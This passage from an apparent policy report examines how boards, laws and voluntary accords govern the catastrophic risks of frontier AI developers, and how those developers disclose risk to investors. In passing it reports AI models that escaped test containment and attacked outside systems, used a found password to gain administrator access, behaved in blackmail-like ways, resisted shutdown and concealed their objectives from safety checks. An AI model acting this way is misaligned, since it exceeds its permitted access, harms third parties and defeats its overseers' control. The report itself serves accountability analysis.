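4. It must concern more than the routine risks of the business.

Boeing's records of completed work show how demanding this is. Managers told the board that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that attempts to fix this had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn saw no red flag because managers were working on this ongoing risk. She also worried that treating thorough reports as evidence of disloyalty would punish directors for setting up the system that *Caremark* requires.

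Her worry is reasonable, since directors who expected every report to end up in a lawsuit would ask for fewer reports. But the court examines whether the directors tried, which is a much easier test to pass than whether passengers were safe. A board can therefore hear for years that a safety problem isn't improving, approve another round of training, and face little risk of liability.

Other judges have been stricter. Yim and colleagues contrast the decision with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, whose directors allegedly let an illegal practice continue for a year and a half while they worked out how to replace the revenue. The court thought that could be bad faith.

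### Suing the directors of an AI developer

Suppose someone steals the imaginary developer's best model and the company loses $2 billion. A shareholder who wants to sue the directors brings a derivative suit, in which she sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

A shareholder who wants to sue directors on the company's behalf can't normally use the court's powers to obtain evidence for her complaint. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility* explains that her main source is a request for the company's books and records. Since 2025, Delaware law has mostly limited such requests to formal documents such as minutes and board papers, so an engineer's alarmed messages to a colleague would probably stay private. She has to plead specific facts showing that at least half the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability.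 Otherwise the board decides whether the company should sue.

The same theft could therefore produce very different cases:

| What the board's records show | Likely result |
|---|---|
| In two years, the board never discussed the security of its models, and no committee was responsible for it | A strong claim, as in *Marchand* |
| In March a committee heard that controls stopped only 95% of simulated thefts. It approved a plan, and in June the figure was 96% | A weak claim, as in the 2026 Boeing case |
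| Lawyers warned that launching would break a security law, and the directors launched anyway to meet a revenue target | A strong claim, closer to the Regions Bank case |

Akerman's *Operational AI Washing* says board records can either shield a company or expose it. After the Boeing decision, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks, escalate problems, and keep records as events happen. A company that follows this advice will have better governance than Blue Bell had, but its models won't necessarily be harder to steal.

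The events at OpenAI in 2026 show which incidents might count as red flags. If nobody told the directors about the suspicious activity that responders noticed on 27 June, it can't support a red-flag claim against them, although it might support one against an officer who saw it. The attack on Hugging Face was public by late July, and a group of state attorneys general then pressed OpenAI for answers, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). If agents escaped from another test and attacked someone else, the directors could hardly say they had no warning. But the attack would do little to help a shareholder who sued after a customer used a model to make a biological weapon, because the misconduct is too different.

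Software has to do much of the monitoring, so AI may also determine what reaches the board. In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Matera (2026) argues that the legal standard stays the same but the evidence of good faith changes. For instance, a director might need to show that the board asked what the monitoring software misses.

### Why such a claim would probably fail

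Delaware judges rarely second-guess how much risk a board takes, but directors have no discretion to break the law knowingly. According to a 2022 decision that Zurn quotes, no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. Launching a model with a 0.2% yearly risk of a damaging theft may be reckless if the company's own limit is 0.1%, but it isn't automatically illegal.

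Lawmakers have also given AI developers few specific duties to breach. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) notes that no AI statute clearly sets out what a company must do when it adopts an AI tool. In financial reporting, by contrast, rules on matters such as audit committees give directors a baseline, according to Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* In June 2026, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* reported that no final Delaware decision had yet applied *Caremark* to a failure of AI governance. Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* argues that boards of companies using AI to improve AI are already exposed. That may be true of a board that never discusses the subject, but the Boeing decision protects a board that discusses it regularly, even if it does so badly.

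New statutes could narrow this gap. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a published limit could become a legal violation. Unfortunately, this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the published limits vague.

Both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against other interests. Delaware's statute gives outsiders no right to enforce this duty, even if the company injures them. Only shareholders can enforce it, and they need at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A company's charter can protect directors from damages, but not for acting in bad faith. Unless the charter says otherwise, a director who gets the balance wrong doesn't count as acting in bad faith for this purpose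 if they have no conflict of interest.

An ordinary oversight claim has no such minimum, and Anthropic's stock market listing greatly increases the number of people who could bring one over future events. They would still be suing over the company's losses. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) raises the question of how to calculate damages when a company has profited from skirting regulations. If an early launch earned the imaginary developer $500 million and a theft cost it $200 million, the directors could argue that the company made a net gain, even if the thief did $1 billion of damage to hospitals.

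### The claims shareholders have filed

Shareholders have sued over AI mainly where the law is already clear. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports an August 2026 suit against Apple's directors and executives over the use of copyrighted material to develop AI. In November an Alphabet shareholder, Phil Rosen, sued 13 directors and officers, including Sundar Pichai, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. According to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training* (2026), he alleges that they knowingly adopted an unlawful strategy of training models on pirated datasets and collecting people's voiceprints without consent. No court has tested his claims, which seek damages for Alphabet and better board oversight of copyright and biometric privacy.

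Rosen can point to an Illinois statute on voiceprints and to earlier settlements that should have put the directors on notice. A shareholder worried about biological weapons would have far less to cite. So directors of AI companies currently face the most pressure under the oversight duty over copyright and privacy, which matter but aren't the risks that safety frameworks address.

### California's suit against OpenAI

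On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI allegedly admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

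OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. Its spokesperson also said that the company has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and the commercial company as defendants, but no director or manager. It also lists 100 unnamed defendants, a common device that lets a plaintiff add people later. California relies on its law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, so it doesn't have to own shares or show that any director acted in bad faith or that OpenAI lost money. It can ask a judge to order safer testing, which for the public is a much more direct remedy than a derivative suit.

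It is less clear that anyone inside OpenAI would bear the penalty personally. The company would pay, whatever the amount, and the manager who restarted the tests on 7 July might lose nothing. The state seeks up to $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. The total could be far larger if the judge counted misleading statements to individual customers. California also seeks any profits OpenAI made from the practices.

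States can sue individuals too. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman personally over harm to ChatGPT's users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists claims including negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Suing a chief executive is simpler than identifying the responsible person three levels down, whose duties may never have been written down.

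### Britain's named managers

The British parliamentary commission that criticised the three lines in 2013 also complained that senior bank executives knew nobody would punish them for what they could not see, and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which applied to banks from March 2016 and to most other financial firms by the end of 2019.

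Regulators must approve anyone who takes a senior management role, such as chief executive, CRO or head of internal audit. Each of these managers has a statement of responsibilities, and a bank also keeps a map of how the responsibilities fit together, so that gaps are visible before anything goes wrong. The firm itself must certify every year that less senior staff who could do serious harm are fit for their jobs. Nearly everyone must follow conduct rules, such as acting with integrity and due care.

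When a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for that area if they failed to take the steps reasonably expected of someone in their position. The original legislation would have made managers prove that they had taken those steps. Parliament removed that requirement before it took effect, so the regulator has to prove that they hadn't.

Public penalties have been rare. In 2018 regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify an anonymous whistleblower. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620. TSB had moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, and many of them then couldn't use their accounts. Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that the supplier was ready, though a Delaware court probably would not have called that bad faith.

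The evidence on behaviour is encouraging but weak. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, the bank supervisor, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed reported a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But firms have a reason to give their supervisor favourable answers, and the survey couldn't show what would have happened without the regime.

Firms have also complained about the regime's cost. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification rules from legislation, so that regulators could replace them with lighter ones, and requiring advance approval for fewer roles. The Treasury and the regulators aimed to halve the regime's burden. Senior managers would still be personally responsible under the proposals.

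Australia began a similar regime for its large banks in 2018. Its successor, the Financial Accountability Regime, has covered banks since March 2024 and insurers and pension trustees since March 2025. Firms register their accountable executives, whose duties include taking reasonable steps to prevent serious breaches of financial law. Regulators can disqualify them. Firms must defer at least 40% of an executive's variable pay for at least four years, unless the amount is small, and reduce variable pay if the executive fails in these duties.

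Deferred pay could matter more than fines at an AI company. An executive with a $5 million annual bonus would have $2 million of each bonus held back, putting about $8 million at stake after four years. A fine the size of Abarca's would be tiny compared with the $400,000 in share value that a three-month delay cost the imaginary developer's CRO.

### Named managers for AI

In 2022 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked whether they should create a dedicated senior management role for AI in banks. Most respondents thought the existing roles were sufficient. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked for clearer guidance on which managers would be accountable when a bank's AI harms customers.

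Extending the idea to the companies that train the models would require rules as well as named managers. At OpenAI, a statement of responsibilities would have established in advance who could restart the cyber evaluations after agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. A regulator could then ask that person what they knew, whom they consulted and why they thought three days was enough. But the British duty applies when a firm has broken a regulatory requirement, so without rules on how to contain a dangerous test, the regulator would have no standard to hold that manager to.

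Critics worry that the named person will become a scapegoat. TSB's case partly supports them, because Abarca was the only individual the regulators fined over a failure that involved a supplier, a board and a chief executive. A company could also give the responsibility to a safety officer who has no power to stop a launch. A regulator can reduce this danger by refusing to approve a role that lacks the authority and staff it needs, and by making the chief executive responsible for the decision to release a model.

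Managers may also protect themselves with paperwork. If a thick file is enough to show "reasonable steps", the head of infrastructure will commission reports on security instead of improving it, much as Power feared. The regulator would have to test whether the steps made sense, and would need people who understand AI to do so. Personal penalties could also discourage good candidates, who are already scarce, or make a manager slower to report a near miss that might end their career. Protecting people who report promptly would reduce that delay, provided it didn't also excuse the decision that caused the incident.

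The regime would have one advantage over any arrangement inside a company, because even a founder who controls the board can't outvote a regulator that can ban them from running the company.

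## What laws and voluntary accords require

The rules that cover frontier AI developers come mainly from the EU and a few US states. Most of these rules require a company to publish how it manages catastrophic risk and to follow what it published. Only the EU's code of practice describes in detail who should own, challenge and check the risk. In September 2026 six companies also promised the White House that they would build a structure that resembles the three lines, but nobody can penalise them if they don't. Neither Britain nor Australia has extended its named-manager regime to frontier AI developers.

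### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning risks of large-scale harm to the public. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) gives these companies a detailed way to show that they comply, though following it isn't conclusive proof. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

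Aleph Alpha, Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed in the summer of 2025, along with more than a dozen smaller companies. xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the part that deals with systemic risk. Meta refused to sign.

Commitment 8 of that chapter covers risk governance. A signatory has to allocate four responsibilities, and the Code presumes that it has done so properly if it follows this arrangement:

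- **Ownership:** the executives who run research or product development manage the risks their work creates, and pass parts of the job down to their managers.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a CRO, oversees risk assessments and monitors how the company manages risk. This person may not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** a head of internal audit, or someone in a similar role, tells the board or another independent body whether the processes are adequate.
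- **Oversight:** a board committee or another independent body supervises all of this.

These are the three lines and the governing body under different names. Small companies may use simpler versions, and any signatory may choose a different arrangement that suits its structure. Gomez and colleagues point out that the company also decides how to organise the assurance and whether to use its own staff or outsiders.

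Of the two best-known signatories, Anthropic made its chief science officer the Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president responsible for both research and safety. Neither arrangement seems to fit the Code's description of the monitoring executive, unless some other executive does the monitoring. Both companies could argue that their arrangements work just as well, but they would have to make that argument to a regulator.

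Commitment 8 also requires the board and top executives to make sure that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money and information, as well as the computing power that a risk team needs to run its own tests.

The Code is less strict about risk culture. Signatories promise to promote a healthy one, and the Code gives examples: leaders explain the safety framework to staff, people can challenge decisions, pay doesn't reward excessive risk-taking, anonymous surveys find that employees are comfortable raising concerns, and the company doesn't retaliate against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Because these are examples and not separate duties, a company could fall short on several of them without clearly breaking the Code, though EU whistleblower law would still apply.

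At least once a year after releasing a model, the company itself has to assess whether its framework is adequate and record any times it didn't follow it. A serious incident or near miss can trigger an earlier assessment, even if it involved another company's similar model. The company has to send the unredacted framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of confirming it. The framework has to state who is responsible for what, so the office can compare these responsibilities with the arrangement above.

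The company also writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. It has to justify them to the AI Office, which limits its choices, but the Code doesn't set a number like the imaginary developer's 0.1%.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and model recalls, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, which could make a risky launch unprofitable. There is little public evidence yet of how the Commission will use these powers.

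CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard that goes far beyond what the industry was doing. The low governance scores in Stelling and colleagues' ratings support this.

The AI Act separately requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have a quality management system, which includes a written account of what managers and other staff are responsible for. A frontier developer isn't covered merely because it trains a powerful model. The requirement was originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

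### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe the company's "internal governance practices" for making sure people carry it out.

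The law doesn't specify those practices. A company could appoint a CRO with a direct line to the board or give the head of research a checklist, and either might satisfy the law if the company described it accurately. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it said the bill would formalise what it and many other developers already did. That overlap with existing practice is a fair argument for passing a law quickly, but it also means the law did little to change how these companies were organised. The law does stop a company from quietly dropping its commitments.

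SB 53 is more specific about whistleblowers. A large developer must let employees who work on catastrophic risks report dangers anonymously, and must tell them each month what it is doing about their reports. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report. This gives the board information that hasn't passed through layers of managers. Anthropic's quarterly updates to its directors fit this requirement.

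SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a leaking test environment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and suitable people inside the company, but not conversations with a journalist or an outside evaluator such as METR. The researchers OpenAI dismissed in October said staff no longer knew which outside contacts the company allowed, and SB 53 would not have settled that question.

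The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If launching early would earn the hypothetical developer $500 million, one maximum penalty would equal 0.2% of that gain. Bad publicity or a court case might worry its executives more.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December on condition that lawmakers brought it closer to SB 53. The revised version also requires large developers to publish a framework that covers internal governance, but lets them design it. It takes effect in January 2027. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee it, and penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

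*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks. It notes that New York's RAISE Act, unlike most of the others, has no whistleblower protections. The state's general labour law partly fills this gap by protecting employees who report a substantial danger to public safety, but it doesn't require companies to provide an anonymous channel or send reports to the board.

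Legislators in both states considered mandatory outside audits but removed them from the final text. Developers only have to disclose whether and how they use third parties. The EU's AI Act doesn't mandate outside audits either, as CSIS notes, but Illinois's SB 315 does require third-party checks.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

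1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during training as well as after release. The company should also make sure that its models don't hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure that managers fix the problems.

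Microsoft and Amazon are not among the signatories. The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to monitor how safe its models are |
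| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt internal standards that set a minimum for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent directors, as a committee, to check whether the company is keeping its commitments |

The accord is voluntary, carries no penalty, and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive the first report in 2028.

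Each company's deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before its deadline for setting minimum standards for its controls, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standards to audit against. The company will also write those standards itself. Between September and December, the description of the internal team changed from checking whether controls work, which is close to internal audit, to monitoring models, which is a first line control. A company that sets up only the monitoring team will meet the deadline but have nobody inside who checks the monitoring.

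The last deadline is the weakest because a company only has to "aim" for one meeting. This weakness matters most at Meta and SpaceX, where one person controls the votes that elect the committee's members.

### The argument over self-policing

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". His AI adviser, David Sacks, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety is how a company earns trust (all reported in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

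The accord has some advantages over legislation. It was much faster, giving companies three months to hire an auditor, whereas RAISE takes effect a year and a half after New York's legislature passed it. It also requires an external auditor and a board committee, which neither SB 53 nor RAISE does. Legislators can later turn a common practice into law more easily than an untried idea, and the accord mentions that possibility. The task force may also let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such an organisation could have enforcement powers, as the one for American stockbrokers can fine and expel its members.

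This accord, however, has no such body behind it. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), although it told developers in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, described the accord as only "a start". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the danger. An extra checking team would help only if executives had to respond to it, and the accord relies on the board committee to make them do so.

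The government has informal ways to punish a company. In June 2026 it used export controls to block foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models, and Anthropic shut both models down. Officials and executives settled the matter in hurried phone calls. Fear of such punishment can make a company keep a promise, but the government can also punish a company that has kept all its promises.

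### Anthropic's draft bill

That experience probably influenced the federal bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress and Politico published on 16 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would require frontier developers to write a safety framework, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would periodically examine both the company and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind the bill covers, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.

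The developer could pay its evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again already has a reason to be lenient.

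The draft bill lets developers choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's policy proposals of June 2026 had included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, so that developers couldn't pick a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The imaginary developer's 0.2% yearly risk of a theft that causes $1 billion in damage is twice the company's own limit, but it would probably not count as imminent.

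The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting. Hashim considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that would license evaluators. However, he prefers Anthropic's provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, and that the damage thresholds came from California law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that some mistakes with frontier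 AI can't be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterwards. The export controls show why Anthropic distrusts that sequence, but they also show that the government can already stop a model informally, by phone. A formal power with a quick appeal would protect both the public and the company better.

### The three lines in each text

| Instrument | First line | Second line | Third line | Board | What it leaves out |
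|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, Commitment 8 | Research and product executives own the risk | A separate executive monitors it | A head of audit or similar role, with outside help as appropriate | A committee or other independent body oversees | A fixed limit on risk, and a right for the monitoring executive to halt a launch |
| SB 53 | The company describes its own practices | Not required | Not required | Directors see staff reports every quarter | Who challenges decisions, and any compulsory audit |
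| RAISE | The company describes its own practices | Not required | Not required | No set role | The same, plus an internal channel for whistleblowers |
| White House accord | Controls on models | No executive to challenge decisions | An internal checking team and an external auditor | An independent committee | Penalties, and a date for the auditor's report |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A safety framework | No role reported | An outside evaluator whom the developer chooses | No role reported | Standards for evaluators |

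A developer could meet every requirement in the table and still launch its model over the risk officer's objection. The EU Code makes this hardest, because the company must state in advance what risk it considers acceptable, and the AI Office can ask why the launch met that standard. In the US, the risk officer's best option would often be to report the launch as a breach of the company's published framework, but that works only if the framework is specific enough to show that the launch violated it.

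## What AI companies tell investors about risk

A developer may be able to satisfy California law with a vague safety framework, but if it sells shares to the public, it must also describe its risks in documents that shareholders can sue over. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the rules for these documents to help investors decide whether to buy the shares. The rules can restrain a company from endangering other people only if investors lose money when it does so and can stop it.

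### What a listed company has to disclose

Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's main set of disclosure rules, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its shares a risky investment. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The discussion should be concise and in plain English (Jones Day, 2020), and it must explain how each risk affects the business or its shares.

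This standard leaves out a lot of harm. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police could have misled detectives, but the incident was too small to change Anthropic's share value.

Under Item 407(h), a company that asks shareholders to elect directors must describe the extent of the board's role in overseeing risk, including how the board does this. Orrick's *Comment Letter Trend* (2023) counted at least 36 letters in 2022 in which the SEC asked companies to expand this description. A company could write that its audit committee reviews AI risk twice a year without revealing what the directors asked or whether they have ever delayed a launch.

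The SEC (2023) standardised what companies disclose about cybersecurity risk management, governance and incidents. A company must report a material incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. This rule would probably cover the theft of an AI developer's model weights but not an attack by the developer's model on someone else's servers, because the rule concerns damage to the company's own systems and data.

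### Why the lawyers write so much

Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a material error or omission in the registration statement without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. The directors and the banks selling the shares can also be liable unless they show that they took reasonable care. Adding another page of warnings therefore costs a company almost nothing compared with what it could owe for leaving out a risk.

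Since 1995, US law has protected many of a listed company's forecasts if meaningful cautionary statements accompany them. That protection doesn't cover forecasts made in an initial public offering (IPO), but courts apply a similar principle of their own.

The SEC amended Item 105 in 2020 to make risk factor disclosures shorter and more specific, according to the National Law Review. But a review of 88 companies' first annual reports under the new rule found that the risk factor sections were getting longer (*SEC Risk Factors Disclosure Analysis*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns in a drafting guide that a "laundry list" of risks can obscure the ones investors should be considering and do the company more harm than good.

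A boilerplate warning also fails as a legal defence when it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders might misuse its users' data when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over that warning, and the Supreme Court left the decision in place a year later. An AI company's lawyers therefore have a strong reason to disclose known incidents in the prospectus.

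### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. Risk factors take up 93 of its 335 pages (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, which would take most people almost five hours to read (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

The most quoted warning in Anthropic's S-1 is that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company also says this concern exists within its own organisation.

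Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In one case, according to Mills, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the four models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also disclosed that AI models, including its own, had behaved in ways that resembled blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.

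Anthropic's models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. The company warns that a misaligned model (one whose aims differ from its developer's) could undermine that work or the training of later models. It also says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". This matters because the company's Risk Reports depend on such measurements.

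Nolan quotes Anthropic as warning that individual insurers, and potentially even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident. Victims might therefore never get full compensation.

### The price of keeping a commitment

Before the filing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could pay less for Anthropic's stock because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests with other interests.

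In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the government use its models for whatever lawful purpose it chose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or go elsewhere.

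This is good evidence that Anthropic will risk revenue for a principle, but weaker evidence that it would hold back a model competitors were about to match. In the risk factors, Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models and that their abilities may advance faster than its safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks it shows that the core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

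### Candour or caution

Mills calls the prospectus "unusually candid" and considers Anthropic the first company in modern history to give investors such extreme warnings. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) describes the list of risks as unusually exhaustive. *The State of AI*, a news site, gives a reason to take such warnings more seriously than Anthropic's earlier ones. It argues that for years, talking about existential risk had little downside for Anthropic and helped distinguish it from competitors, but that the company can be held legally liable for what it says in a prospectus.

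The length of a risk disclosure is poor evidence of candour on its own. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose machines are not generally thought to threaten civilisation, used 50,400 words in Mills's comparison.

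Mowshowitz goes further and thinks Anthropic plays down the danger. He says the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering, and understates how much it would give up for safety. He argues that it wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much like a normal company as possible.

Mills has the better case on events, because an investor can learn from the prospectus what a model did with a stolen password. On the size of the danger, Mowshowitz is more convincing, because the statement that AI "could pose" an existential risk is consistent with very different probabilities. An investor might read it as a chance of one in a million, while Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan.

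Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that AI's harms appear in the prospectus only as possible costs to Anthropic. He compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he built with Oxfam, and found one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He wants Anthropic to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", on the harms to everyone else.

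Chakravorti is promoting his own register, and Item 105 does not require the information he says is missing. But Delaware law already requires a public benefit corporation to report at least every two years on how it has served the people its conduct affects. He finds that Anthropic's reporting describes effort more than results. The statute requires the report to go to shareholders, so the people affected may not see it unless the company chooses to publish it.

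### What other companies disclose

SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to its risk factors, by Ortutay's count. In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta treated AI mainly as a source of lawsuits, regulation and damage to their reputations. Microsoft warned that algorithms may be flawed and training data biased. The risks Meta listed included misinformation, harmful content and infringement of intellectual property. These companies earn most of their money from other products, so a reasonable investor might care less about their AI risks, even if one of their models could do the public as much harm as Claude could.

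OpenAI's risk factors are not yet public because it filed for an IPO confidentially in June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports. In September, Sam Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). The listing is now due in the first half of 2027. Once the prospectus is published, its account of the Hugging Face attack will be worth comparing with California's complaint.

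Disclosure of AI risk has grown quickly among large US companies generally. The Conference Board, a business research group, found that 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The most common was damage to reputation, which 38% disclosed. *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that 20% of companies disclosed three or more such risks, citing an undated round of a study by Deloitte and the University of Southern California.

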